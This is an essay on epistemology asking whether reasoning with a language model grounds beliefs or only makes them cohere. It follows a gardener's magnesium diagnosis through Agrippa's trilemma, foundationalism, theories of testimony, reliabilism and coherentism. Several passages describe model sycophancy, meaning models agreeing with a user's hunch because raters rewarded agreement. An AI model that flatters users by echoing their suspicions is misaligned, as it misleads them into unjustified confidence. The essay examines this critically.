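# Can human and AI co-reasoning ground beliefs, or only make them cohere?

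## The regress of reasons and what it means to reason with a model

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable belief. One of its oldest problems starts from the demand that anyone who believes something should have a good reason for it. But a reason is usually another belief, which needs a good reason too. Philosophers call this the regress of reasons, and they have disagreed for more than two thousand years about where it ends, or whether it has to end.

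People now do much of their reasoning in conversation with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Someone brings a hunch, trades reasons with the model, and ends in agreement with it. The conclusion often feels well supported. Whether it is depends partly on one's view of the regress of reasons, because a conversation can supply reasons for as long as anyone asks, without anyone measuring the thing under discussion.

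### A gardener's diagnosis

A gardener, for example, notices in July that her tomato plants are turning yellow. She has read somewhere about magnesium deficiency, suspects that this is the cause, and asks a model whether she is right. The reply supports her suspicion. It explains that magnesium is part of the chlorophyll molecule, and that a plant running short of it moves what it has from old leaves to new ones, so the lower leaves yellow first, between the veins. She checks and finds that the lower leaves are the worst affected. The next reply adds that rain washes magnesium out of sandy soil and that feeds rich in potassium hinder its uptake. Her soil is sandy, June was wet, and she has been using tomato feed every week. By the end of the evening, she has worked out with the model half a dozen beliefs that fit together and point to magnesium deficiency, but she has not sent a leaf or soil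 sample to a laboratory for testing.

She believes the plant lacks magnesium because its lower leaves are yellow between the veins. She connects the yellowing to magnesium because the model's reply explained the link, and she relies on the reply because the model's advice about blight last year was good. If asked how she knows that advice was good, she can respond in three ways. She can stop there and hold, without further reason, that the model is reliable about plants. She can reason in a circle, counting the magnesium diagnosis as one more thing the model got right. Or she can find another reason and face the same question about that.

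The questioning relies on a principle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. To be justified in believing a conclusion on the basis of evidence, a person needs justification for believing the evidence and for believing that it makes the conclusion probable. If a man says Fred will die soon because Fred has cancer, but the cancer is only a hunch, his conclusion is unjustified. It would also be unjustified if he pointed instead to a short "lifeline" on Fred's palm, because he can see the line but has no reason to connect it with how long Fred will live.

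The gardener can see the yellow leaves for herself, but the link between yellow leaves and magnesium comes almost entirely from the model. Some philosophers think the second part of the principle is too demanding. On their view, she needs a justified belief about the link only when she wants to defend the claim that her belief is justified, which is a different and harder task. If they are wrong, one regress becomes many, because every link needs support, and so does the link between that support and what it supports.

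### Agrippa's trilemma

Aristotle already knew the argument. In *Posterior Analytics*, he described people who concluded from it that nobody understands anything, because proofs either lead back forever or stop at principles that nobody has proved. Aristotle agreed that no one can go through infinitely many things, but he rejected their conclusion.

Later Greek sceptics turned the argument into a technique. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, Sextus Empiricus lists five "modes" for bringing a person to suspend judgement, traditionally attributed to Agrippa. The three most important apply when someone asserts a claim and the sceptic asks for a reason. If the speaker gives none, the claim is a bare assumption. If the reason is the claim itself, or something already used, the argument is circular. If the reason is new, the sceptic asks for a reason for that too. Nobody can keep producing new reasons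 forever, so the speaker eventually falls silent or repeats something.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on skepticism rebuilds this exchange as a formal argument, known as Agrippa's trilemma. In simplified wording it runs:

1. A justified belief is either basic, meaning that its justification does not come from other beliefs, or inferential, meaning that at least some of it does.
2. There are no basic justified beliefs.
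3. So any justified belief owes its justification to its place in a chain of beliefs.
4. Every such chain goes on without end, or contains a circle, or contains a belief that has no justification.
5. An endless chain justifies nothing.
6. A circular chain justifies nothing.
7. A chain containing unjustified beliefs justifies nothing.
8. So there are no justified beliefs.

Each premise looks plausible on its own, but the conclusion looks absurd. The ancient sceptics accepted the practical consequence and suspended judgement about everything, including whether suspending judgement is the right attitude. A sceptic would have the gardener hold no opinion on whether her plants lack magnesium, rather than tell her they have plenty. The laboratory test would not settle the question for him, since he could ask what reason she has to trust the laboratory.

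Most philosophers instead look for a false premise. Foundationalists reject the second, holding that some beliefs have justification that does not come from other beliefs, but usually from experience. Coherentists reject the assumption behind the sixth, that support runs in one direction from belief to belief. They hold that beliefs are justified together, by how well they support one another within a whole system. Infinitists reject the fifth, holding that justification needs an endless, non-repeating series of reasons, which must be available to the believer though nobody has to recite them all.

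A smaller group rejects the seventh premise. On a view that goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, chains of reasons end in posits, beliefs that are neither justified nor unjustified and that people have to take for granted to justify anything else. The worry is that almost any belief could then serve as a starting point. Hasan, in *The Structure of Justification*, calls the general idea of resting justification on unjustified beliefs "garbage foundationalism". In his example, a man over six feet tall believes, without justification, that aliens have abducted everyone over six feet. He validly infers that they have abducted him, but the inference doesn't justify his conclusion.

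The same considerations can also support foundationalism, through what BonJour (1978) called the epistemic regress argument. If circles, endless chains and unjustified starting points cannot justify beliefs, and some beliefs are justified, then some beliefs must be basic. The sceptic and the foundationalist both reject those three options, but they disagree about whether it is more certain that people have some justified beliefs or that no belief can be basic. The argument also depends on ruling out all three options, and coherentists and infinitists each deny that one of them can be ruled out.

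### Having support and being able to see it

All of this depends on what "justified" means. A belief is justified when it is reasonable to hold it as probably true, and justification comes in degrees. Justification differs from truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* gives the example of a physicist in the late 1700s who understood Newton's arguments, knew that every other physicist accepted them, and so had excellent justification for a theory that Einstein later showed to be wrong. Someone who reads three o'clock off a stopped clock, at exactly three o'clock, has a decent reason for a true belief but is right only by luck. So if the laboratory finds that the gardener's plants lack magnesium, that will not settle whether she was justified in thinking so in July.

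She could also have good reasons for her belief without holding it because of them. Suppose she believed the diagnosis because she had already bought a large bag of Epsom salts (magnesium sulphate) and wanted to use it. The pattern on the leaves would still be a reason to suspect a magnesium deficiency, but her belief would not be based on it. Philosophers would say she had propositional justification, because she had good reasons for the claim, but lacked doxastic justification, which requires believing the claim on the basis of those reasons. The difference matters in conversations with models because the belief often comes before the reasons. She already had magnesium in mind when she started the conversation, and most of her reasons came later.

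Philosophers also disagree about whether she must be able to see what supports her belief. Internalists hold that justification depends on what is in her mind and open to reflection, such as her experiences, her memories and the reasons she could give if asked. Externalists hold that it depends on how the belief came about, and above all on whether the process was reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs. On this view, she doesn't need to know that the process is reliable.

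Internalists and externalists both have strong arguments. Internalists can point to the case of a person whose experiences and beliefs match yours exactly, but whose illusions are fed by a demon. Nearly all her beliefs about the world around her are false, and her way of forming them is unreliable, yet she seems exactly as reasonable as you are. Externalists reply that internalism makes justification too subjective, because it comes close to treating reasoning as good whenever the reasoner is disposed to approve of it. Internalists answer that externalists have changed the question, which was how a person can tell, from her own perspective, whether to believe something. Reliability that she cannot detect does not help her do that, they argue. "Warrant" is a convenient word for what both sides care about, which is the support that a belief has, whether or not the believer can state it.

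*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila 2025) applies the distinction to chatbots. On Hila's account, a model reliably passes on information whose basis other people have already worked out, which is roughly what an externalist asks for, but it has no reflective grasp of why the information is true. Hila holds that only reflective justification yields knowledge, and fears that people who lean on reliable answers will stop acquiring it. An externalist would dispute the first claim. The account also largely takes reliability for granted, though reliability varies with the question and with how someone asks it. In the gardener's case, an externalist needs to know how often replies of this sort are correct when the user has already named the diagnosis.

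### How a language model produces an answer

That depends on how a language model produces its replies. A language model is an artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable numerical weights. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that developers set those weights in stages. During pretraining, the network processes text from websites, books, articles and other sources, often trillions of words. At each point it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The resulting model continues text well but follows instructions poorly. Developers then train it on sample prompts paired with suitable responses, and after that on responses that people have ranked, which pushes its output towards what the raters preferred.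 Developers want the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, but raters can also reward agreement for its own sake, which is one source of what researchers call sycophancy.

When the gardener types her question, it becomes part of the text that the model continues. The network computes probabilities for the next token, adds a token to the text, and repeats this with the longer text. Her wording can therefore affect every token that follows. "Are my tomatoes short of magnesium?" may get a different reply from "Why are my tomatoes turning yellow?"

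Although no step in this process examines her soil, the training text connects the reply to real tomatoes, since much of it goes back to people who grew them, fed them and sent leaves to laboratories. Millière and Buckner regard this kind of link as indirect but arguably genuine. Developers can also connect a model to tools such as a search engine, a database or a program that runs calculations, whose results are added to the text that the model continues. These tools can supply information that came from neither the user nor the training, but not the result of a soil test that nobody has run.

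Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude that a model's reasons count for nothing because it merely predicts words. Later training optimises for more than prediction, and the goal that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system can do. It is also a mistake to read the reasons on the screen as a record of how the model reached its answer. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this improves their results. Yet the same survey cites evidence that the logical validity of those steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct. The gardener can judge the model's explanation as an argument, but it is much weaker as evidence of what happened inside the network.

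Whether models believe anything is disputed, and some accounts of reasoning are demanding enough to exclude models altogether. The gardener's problem doesn't depend on settling either question, because it concerns whether her own belief is justified.

### Reasoning together

In medical ethics, Salloch and Eriksen (2024) use "co-reasoning" in *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* to describe a doctor and a patient reasoning together about the output of a machine-learning system. They want patients to be "fellow workers" whose questions oblige the doctor to state reasons, partly because clinicians tend to defer to automated recommendations even when their own judgement was better.

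In *Co-Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision-Making*, Holm and Ploug (2024) reply by comparing doctors to car mechanics. A mechanic should explain the diagnosis to a customer who asks, and respond properly to a polite challenge, but the customer may also leave the car and collect it later without discussing the repair. Patients should likewise have the chance to co-reason but no duty to do so. Holm and Ploug also object to Salloch and Eriksen's remark that an explanation succeeds in this setting when it establishes trust. A doctor who believed that would mention the reassuring facts about a system and leave out the others. The objection also applies to the gardener, whose growing confidence over the evening does not measure how good the explanations were.

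In both papers, people reason with each other about a machine's output. Co-reasoning here means instead that a user and a model exchange claims, reasons and objections on the way to a shared conclusion. This excludes simple lookups, such as asking a chatbot for the boiling point of ethanol and copying down the number.

In such an exchange, a model can supply both claims and arguments. The gardener has no independent grounds for thinking that potassium hinders the uptake of magnesium, so her warrant for believing it is only as good as the model's reliability on such points. But if plants move magnesium out of their old leaves, then a shortage should show in those leaves first, and she can follow that step for herself. The step would be just as good if it came from another source. Most replies mix claims and arguments, and she needs to pay some attention to notice which parts she has checked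 and which she has simply accepted.

A model can also be used to look for flaws in a conclusion. Surviving criticism supports a conclusion only if a serious objection would probably have come up had there been one. The gardener's conversation included no such criticism. A shortage of nitrogen can turn the lower leaves of a tomato plant yellow, but so can waterlogged roots, several diseases and age. She never asked about other causes, and none of the replies mentioned one.

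## The foundationalist view that reasons must end somewhere secure

By the end of the evening the gardener has half a dozen beliefs, several of them inferred from others. Foundationalists ask how any of these beliefs came to be justified in the first place. Their main argument is that inference passes justification on but does not create it. If she is justified in believing that heavy rain washes magnesium out of sandy soil, and that June was wet, she can become justified in believing that her soil has lost magnesium. If she only guessed that June was wet, the inference is just as valid, but it does not justify her in believing the conclusion.

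So an inference shows her only that the conclusion is reasonable if the premises are. Hasan reports a comparison with value. Money is valuable for what it buys, but if everything were valuable only as a means to something else, nothing would be valuable. In the same way, if every belief were justified only on condition that some other belief was, none would be justified. A longer chain of beliefs adds more conditions, and so does a circle. Some beliefs must therefore get their justification from something other than beliefs. Coherentists and infinitists reply that justification belongs to a whole structure of beliefs and isn't passed from one belief to the next.

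Foundationalists can also argue from examples, as the philosopher James Pryor does. A person with a headache is justified in believing that she has one, and it is hard to name any other belief she is relying on. The same is true of the belief that two marbles are twice as many as one. Unlike the regress argument, this argument does not depend on ruling out every rival view. But it shows only that some beliefs are basic, and foundationalists must also show that all the others rest on them.

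### Certain foundations and fallible ones

René Descartes wanted foundations that could not be false. Strict versions of foundationalism accept only such foundations, usually beliefs about one's own present experience and a few self-evident truths. These beliefs are secure but support very little. The gardener could start from the fact that she seems to see yellow patches between green lines, but she could not deduce from it that there is a real plant in the garden, let alone anything about the magnesium in it.

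Moderate foundationalists, who are now the majority, drop the demand for certainty. A basic belief needs only enough justification of its own to be reasonable, and later evidence can take that justification away. The gardener believes from perception that the lower leaves are yellow, from memory that she has used tomato feed every week, and from rational insight that if a plant moves magnesium out of its old leaves, a shortage will show there first. Each of these sources can be wrong. If she learned that she had been looking at the leaves through tinted plastic, she would have to reconsider their colour, but she can trust her eyes without first proving that the light is normal.

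Moderate foundationalism seems to make some justification too easy to get. Suppose someone is justified in believing that a table is red because it looks red. If the table is red, then it is not a white table under red lamps. Hasan notes that many philosophers find it implausible that a person could rule out trick lighting just by looking at the table and drawing that inference. Moderate foundationalists have to accept that this is possible or explain why it isn't.

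Foundationalists must also say what makes a belief fit to be basic. Holding it can't be enough, or any prejudice would qualify. Some require that things seem to the person to be as she believes, others that she be directly aware of the fact itself, and others that a reliable process produce the belief. The gardener's belief that potassium hinders the uptake of magnesium does not obviously pass any of these tests, because she read it in a reply rather than seeing it, remembering it or working it out.

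### Whether a reply counts as testimony

People learn most of what they know about the world from what others tell them, which philosophers call testimony. Thomas Reid, in the eighteenth century, thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe one another, and that children could learn nothing if they had to check what they were told before believing it. More recently, Tyler Burge argued that people are entitled to accept what they understand someone to be presenting as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to, because intelligible speech is normally a sign of a rational source. C. A. J. Coady argued that nobody can check whether testimony is reliable in general without relying on more testimony. On this view, people may accept testimony by default, much as they accept perception, and give it up when something counts against it.

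If the default covers models, the gardener may take each reply at face value until she finds a reason not to, but the arguments for the default are about people. Pretraining rewards a model for likely text, true or not, so fluency is a much weaker sign of truthfulness in a model than in a person. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model trained on text inherits the products of human testimony without becoming a testifier. What the model inherits supports a belief only if corrections that people made in light of the facts survived the selection and training. The paper predicts that general patterns will survive better than a claim's sources, exact wording or accompanying reasons for doubt. A reply about potassium might then state a well-established regularity but omit the conditions under which it holds.

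DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, argues that we can't trust models by default because default trust requires a hearer to watch for signs of unreliability, and a model has no face or tone of voice to watch. DuVall adds that choosing probable tokens may itself always be a reason for distrust, but the way a sentence was produced counts against it only if sentences produced that way are often false. The gardener has a more specific reason for doubt, because she named magnesium in her question and models tend to agree with their users. Once she knows about that tendency, she can no longer accept the diagnosis by default, although she might still accept what the reply said about chlorophyll.

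David Hume held that people are right to believe reports only because experience has shown them that reports usually match the facts. Elizabeth Fricker defends a modern version of this view, in which a hearer should judge whether a speaker is sincere and competent by asking what best explains the statement. If a friend reports seeing flying saucers, for example, she may be joking, mistaken or right. DuVall doubts that anyone can do this with a model, which has no evident motive to be honest or to lie and tends to answer whether or not it has good grounds.

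Fricker's question is still worth asking when sincerity is not at issue. The reply may have favoured magnesium because the gardener's description fits a magnesium deficiency, or because she had asked about it. She could start a new conversation, describe the leaves without suggesting a cause, and see whether magnesium comes up. For now, her only independent support is the good advice about blight last year, which is a single success on a different problem.

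DuVall concludes that a model can in principle meet eight of eleven criteria for a credible expert, including a good record in its field, yet fails as an ordinary testifier on all three accounts tested. The third account, Jennifer Lackey's, combines the other two and adds that the surroundings must be suitable. For example, a visitor to a town of liars who happens to ask directions from the only honest person there is merely lucky to hear the truth. DuVall treats models as a similar case, citing studies from 2023 to 2025 that found them unreliable on many topics. But models have changed a good deal since then, and their error rates vary so much between topics that no single verdict could cover both a textbook question about chlorophyll and a diagnosis from a description.

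Other philosophers think a model cannot testify at all. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) start from Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to take responsibility for defending it and acting on it. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but does not really mean it, because the child has no idea that this is a reason to leave. Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines cannot assert anything because they can't be held responsible for anything, so their outputs give people no reason for belief until a human vouches for them.

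Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, reach a similar conclusion from two requirements for assertion. An asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and others must be able to sanction it when it gets them wrong. Models that developers have trained for correctness may meet the first requirement, they say, but not the second. Fricker argued in a 2023 talk, *Real and Fake Testimony*, that what voice assistants and ChatGPT produce is "fake testimony". DuVall replies that people ask models questions, get answers and form beliefs just as they do with human speakers, so theories of testimony are the best tools available whatever a model is.

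The disagreement matters less to the gardener than it seems to. A speaker who can lose a reputation has a motive to be accurate, and if a source lacks that motive, the gardener has one less reason to trust it. But the source can still be accurate for other reasons, as a thermometer is.

### Reading a model as an instrument

Philosophers distinguish an informant, whom people can question and hold to account, from a mere source of information such as a thermometer. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) uses this distinction to describe how people treat AI systems. People consider an informant's honesty as well as its accuracy, but they only check whether a thermometer is calibrated. Brandom describes an intermediate case, a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. The parrot does not understand what it is saying, but anyone who knows how reliable it is can infer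 from a squawk that something red is nearby.

Sparrow and Flenady think the outputs of AI systems are like the squawks. They do not require whoever vouches for a machine to be able to explain how it works. It can be enough that a person with a record of sound judgement has watched it perform well over time. But answering a challenge with "the machine said so" does not justify the claim, and at best excuses a mistake.

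On this third option, a reply is not a foundation for the gardener's beliefs. She perceives only that certain words are on her screen. To infer a fact about potassium from them, she must also believe that words like these are usually true, and this is the belief she has trouble supporting.

The thermometer comparison also fails for her plants. A thermometer touches what it measures, while the model works from her description of the leaves, or at best a photograph. Her suspicions can also influence the model's reply, whereas a thermometer's reading doesn't depend on what its owner suspects. The comparison works better for general claims, such as that plants move magnesium from old leaves to new. There the reply draws on what plant scientists have found and written down, and her suspicions can influence it less. Default trust and Fricker's test led to the same conclusion, that the gardener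 has better support for the general botany than for the diagnosis.

### Reliability, and which process has to have it

A belief based on an instrument reading needs support from a further belief only if the user must have a reason to trust the instrument. Alvin Goldman, an externalist, denied that the user needs such a reason. His 1979 theory, reliabilism, requires only that the process behind a belief tends to produce true beliefs. Perception can supply basic beliefs because it does not start from other beliefs. Reasoning, which starts from other beliefs, only has to give true conclusions when those beliefs are true. On this view, the regress ends in reliable perception or memory.

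The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). A simulation may run through far more steps than anyone could check, but on their view, computational reliabilism, researchers are still justified in believing its results if it produces trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Formanek look for evidence of reliability in testing, in whether results hold when the set-up changes, in a history of successes and failures, and in expert judgement.

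Durán extended the theory to machine learning in *Beyond transparency* (2025), which treats reliability as a propensity. An algorithm's reliability depends on what it would do across a suitable range of cases, not only on its record. The evidence for it can include methods, measurements and professional practices. People trust a microscope because it works properly, they know how to use it, and others have confirmed what they saw. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) take much the same attitude to language models. They think a model's outputs can be justified even if it has no understanding, provided it reliably tracks the truth. According to *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, most people already take this attitude to machine learning without putting it into words.

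Reliabilism has a well-known difficulty, the generality problem. The process that produces a belief belongs to many types, which can differ in reliability. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of someone who believes that there is a computer in front of her. The belief comes from vision, from vision in good conditions, and from vision in good conditions at that place and time. If the type is too broad, a glimpse in fog and a long look in daylight count as equally reliable. If it is so narrow that it contains only one case, the process is perfectly reliable whenever the belief happens to be true.

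With a language model there are even more types of process to choose from, and the choice matters. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about plants. It gets 98 per cent of the 900 textbook questions right, and 60 per cent of the 100 diagnoses in which the user has already named a cause. Altogether it answers 942 questions correctly, so it is 94 per cent reliable about plants, but it is only 60 per cent reliable when a gardener asks whether her hunch is correct. Both figures accurately describe the process behind her belief, and reliabilism has no rule for choosing which of them determines how justified she is.

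Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define the process by its task, its AI system and its protocol, meaning how the person consults the system and uses what it provides. Reliability then belongs to this whole arrangement as people repeat it over many cases. This suits a clinic where doctors classify skin lesions with the same system every day. The gardener, however, has no protocol, because she asked whatever came into her head and might have asked something else another evening.

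*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) also assesses individual answers, sorting recommendations by how widely they are supported. Some have no support in the user's situation, some have it only if unstated details turn out a certain way, and others have it throughout the situation or even beyond it. The paper classifies each recommendation by testing the model's behaviour. The magnesium diagnosis would probably belong in the second class, because the gardener never mentioned how well her soil drains, and the advice is wrong if the roots are waterlogged. This classification is more useful to her than an average for all plant questions. However, the paper separates warrant from correctness, and a model could consistently give a false answer.

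Reliability may not be enough for knowledge even when everyone agrees on the process. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that a highly accurate model can fail to provide knowledge, and compares this failure to cases of justified belief that is true only by luck. The gardener would be in that position if her diagnosis was correct but she would have received a different one had she asked a slightly different question.

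### What reliable transmission leaves out

Hila makes a more basic objection, that reliability alone does not give reflective knowledge, which requires access to the reasons that make a belief well founded. One person might follow each step of the proof that some infinite numbers are larger than others, while another accepts the result because mathematicians are dependable. Hila thinks only the first has reflective knowledge. The second has what the philosopher Ernest Sosa calls animal knowledge, a true belief from a reliable source. Hila thinks models, like the second person, lack reflective knowledge.

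Hila does not expect everyone to check everything. A bridge engineer relies on equations that others derived, and commuters rely on the engineer. Justification is spread across a society, and it holds as long as people reason carefully in their own fields and monitor the sources they use for the rest. Hila's main argument for putting reflection first is that it explains how knowledge grows. For example, engineers can revise a safety standard when the evidence changes because someone knows why the standard exists.

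The argument is convincing about communities, because if nobody understood the reasons for a standard, nobody would know when to change it. It is less convincing about individuals. By Hila's own account, a student who learns chemistry from a textbook depends on reliable transmission, and so does the gardener when she accepts a reply about chlorophyll. If the student's belief is respectable, the gardener's could be too, given an equally reliable source. In 2024, Hila also described models as passing on what people had already worked out. Models have since found proofs that no person had found, so someone who accepts such a result on trust may be relying on reasoning that no human has yet followed.

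### Two objections to stopping

BonJour's 1978 paper presents the regress problem as the main motive for foundationalism and then argues against the view. A basic belief must have some feature that makes it a good place to stop, or stopping there would be arbitrary. Suppose the feature is that the belief comes from clear perception. The believer then seems to need to believe both that her belief has this feature and that beliefs with the feature are likely to be true. If she believes both, her original belief rests on an argument and is not basic. If she doesn't, then as far as she can tell, stopping there is arbitrary.

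The usual reply, due to William Alston, is that this confuses being justified with showing that one is justified. A belief can be justified by a feature the believer has never thought about, just as food nourishes people who know nothing about digestion. The reply is good, but it applies only to beliefs that really have the feature. The gardener can't stop at "the model is reliable about plants" merely because she has to stop somewhere. On a reliabilist view, she may stop there only if the model is in fact reliable on questions like hers. On an internalist view, she needs something within her own perspective to support that belief.

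The other objection is to the foundationalist claim that an experience, such as the look of a leaf, can justify the belief that the leaf is yellow. Wilfrid Sellars attacked this idea in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), and philosophers usually present his attack as a dilemma: the experience fails to provide a foundation whether it represents the leaf as yellow or represents nothing. If it represents the leaf as yellow, it might be wrong, and the gardener needs a reason to trust it. If it represents nothing, it is a bare sensation, like an itch. It can then cause her belief but cannot be a reason for it, because it does not bear on whether the belief is true.

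Many foundationalists reply that an experience can represent the world without needing justification itself. The gardener did not reach her experience by reasoning, and nobody could criticise her for having it. Hasan finds this incomplete because it explains why the demand for reasons stops at the experience, but not why an experience that might be inaccurate should support any belief. Some philosophers therefore appeal to a direct awareness that includes the fact itself, so that nobody could have the awareness if the fact did not hold. This is plausible for a headache but much harder to defend for a tomato, because a hallucinated tomato can look exactly like a real one. Reliabilists reply more simply that experience supports belief because both are reliably connected to the world, but they then have to say that the victim of a deceiving demon is not justified.

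Each of these replies has difficulties, but the dilemma itself has the implausible consequence that looking at a leaf gives a person no reason to believe anything about its colour. It also brings out a difference between experience and a model's reply. Seeing a yellow patch is not something a person supports with an argument. But if a model says that potassium hinders magnesium, it makes sense to ask why, and there is an answer in plant physiology. Because the model's claim so naturally calls for further reasons, it is an odd candidate for a secure place where reasoning ends.

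### Certainties that nobody has cause to question

In *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein compares the convictions at which reasons end to the hinges on which a door turns, because they must stay fixed for doubt and enquiry to be possible. Lavoisier could doubt a theory of combustion and test it in his laboratory, but he did not doubt that substances behave tomorrow much as they do today, since otherwise he could have learned nothing from his experiments.

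Crispin Wright has turned this into a theory of entitlement. People may take for granted what an enquiry presupposes, as long as they have no particular reason to doubt it and any attempt to prove it would rest on assumptions that are no more secure. These conditions are meant to rule out "garbage foundationalism". The gardener is entitled to assume that her garden did not come into existence last week. She is not entitled to assume that the model diagnoses plants well, because gardening does not presuppose this and she could test the model on plants whose problems she already knows.

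Michael Williams argues that ordinary practice does not follow the rules of Agrippa's game, in which the believer has to keep giving reasons while the sceptic only has to keep asking for them. In ordinary practice, a person may hold a belief until someone gives a reason to doubt it. A gardener does not have to answer a bare "How do you know?", but does have to say something about nitrogen if the challenger points out that a shortage of it also turns the lower leaves yellow.

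Wang and Lu (2026), in *How Can Large Language Models Advance Knowledge Justification*, published in Chinese, combine this idea with Brandom's picture of conversation as a kind of scorekeeping. They write *s* = *f*(*c*, *t*), where the score *s* is how far the questioner thinks the defence of a claim has succeeded. The variable *t* is the time at which a reason comes up, and *c* sums up the exchange, including the defender's skill, how critical the questioner is, and how much both want to agree. The aim is the best score available in the circumstances, with no fixed standard of proof.

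Wang and Lu think the scheme can accommodate all three classic answers to the regress. For a foundationalist, the score peaks at a self-evident reason; for an infinitist, it rises without end; and for a coherentist, it carries over smoothly from one set of claims to the next. To include a language model, they multiply the score by a factor *M*, which measures how closely the model follows human ways of talking. They estimate *M* by dividing the probability the model assigns to a text by the probability of that text in human writing. From this and other evidence, they conclude that models can take part in the exchange as equals and so help to answer the sceptic. They grant that they lack the data to give the formula a strict quantitative meaning, and they do not claim to answer every sceptical objection.

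The trouble is that the score records the questioner's confidence, which a wish to agree can raise as easily as a good reason can. The gardener's score was very high by the end of the evening. The factor *M* does not help, because a value near 1 means that the model produces a sentence about as often as people write it, and people write false sentences too. Wang and Lu describe how a conversation reaches the point where nobody wants to keep asking, but it can reach that point without a good answer.

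Williams's own view works better here, because it makes justification depend on whether there is cause for a challenge. But it leaves open who has to notice the cause. If a belief stays justified until somebody objects, the safest way to keep it justified is to talk only to agreeable partners. If it loses its justification as soon as there is a good objection, voiced or not, the gardener's diagnosis was unjustified all evening, because any experienced grower would have asked her about nitrogen and drainage.

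## The coherentist view that beliefs support one another

People hold thousands of beliefs at once, and coherentists think justification belongs first to the whole system. On this view, a single belief is justified because it belongs to a coherent system and adds to its coherence. Coherentists reject the foundationalist search for a place where reasons can properly stop, because they think it wrongly assumes that justification passes along a line from one belief to the next. They agree that if justification worked that way, a circle of reasons would be useless.

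The Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong compared beliefs that support one another to playing cards, which can stand up only by leaning on one another. In *Coherence & Confirmation*, Poston (2021) finds the same idea in Carneades, a Greek sceptic who compared judging what is true to diagnosing a fever. A good doctor relies on a cluster of signs, including a high temperature, flushing and thirst, rather than the pulse alone.

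BonJour's *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) gives the best-known modern version of the view. He accepted that everyday justification is linear. The gardener gives a reason, perhaps a reason for that, and stops at something nobody present disputes, such as that June was wet. But if someone questions all her beliefs at once, she has no further belief to cite and can only ask how well they fit together. BonJour denied that this is circular, because at that level a belief depends on the whole system rather than on another particular belief. He also held that a belief is true if it matches the world, and that coherence is a sign of this match rather than what makes the belief true.

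### What makes a system coherent

Coherence takes more than consistency. Beliefs about tomatoes and beliefs about French kings are consistent, but they do nothing for each other. Hauptli (2013), in *Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5*, goes through BonJour's five criteria, which in simplified wording are:

1. A coherent system contains no contradictions.
2. It contains few beliefs that make one another improbable. Someone who thinks that her plants have a certain disease, and that the disease is extremely rare where she lives, does not contradict herself, but the two beliefs fit badly.
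3. Its coherence rises with the number and strength of the inferences that connect its beliefs.
4. Its coherence falls if it splits into parts with little connection between them.
5. Its coherence falls with each anomaly that it leaves unexplained.

BonJour does not say how to weigh these criteria when one system does better on connections and another on anomalies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* also points out that the third criterion favours large systems. Six beliefs can form 15 pairs and twelve can form 66, so a long conversation may look more coherent than a short one just because it is longer. The entry suggests dividing the number of connections by the number of beliefs, but this only partly helps, because if every pair is connected, the result still rises from 2.5 for six beliefs to 5.5 for twelve.

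Even the first criterion, consistency, is very hard to meet. Hauptli cites the philosopher Robert Fogelin, who doubted that any adult's beliefs are all consistent, and a calculation by Christopher Cherniak of how long checking them would take. An ideal computer using a truth table to check 138 logically independent beliefs would need about twenty billion years, even if it checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton. People can therefore approach BonJour's ideal of coherence, but nobody can confirm that they have reached it.

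### Meeting objections and comparing explanations

In Keith Lehrer's version of coherentism, a person is justified in accepting a claim if what she already accepts allows her to meet every objection an imagined critic can think of. This test does not require a measure of the whole system's coherence. The critic may object that the claim is false or that the person is in no position to tell. If she claims to see a tree, the critic may say that she is hallucinating, or that she could not tell whether she was.

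A critic could tell the gardener that her plants are short of nitrogen. A nitrogen shortage usually yellows the whole leaf, and hers are yellow between the veins, but she doesn't know enough about nitrogen to give this answer. The critic could also say that she can't tell one cause of yellowing from another by eye, and she has no answer to that either. So on Lehrer's account her diagnosis is not justified, although it fits everything that came up during the evening. This seems right, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone raised the objections. Erik Olsson has complained that it is hard to see how a belief can fit a system except by making the whole more coherent, in which case Lehrer needs a measure of overall coherence after all.

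In Paul Thagard's theory, coherence is based on explanation. A hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains, and hypotheses that together explain something cohere with each other, though less strongly when the explanation needs more of them. Similar hypotheses cohere if they explain similar evidence. Contradictory claims conflict, and so do rival explanations of the same fact unless they are connected. Coherence is equally strong in both directions. Observation reports are somewhat acceptable on their own, and the acceptability of any claim depends on how it coheres with the rest.

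Thagard turns these principles into a problem that a computer can solve. Each pair of claims that cohere or clash sets a constraint. A person satisfies it by accepting both or rejecting both if the claims cohere, and by accepting one and rejecting the other if they clash. She should divide the claims into accepted and rejected so as to satisfy as many constraints as possible.

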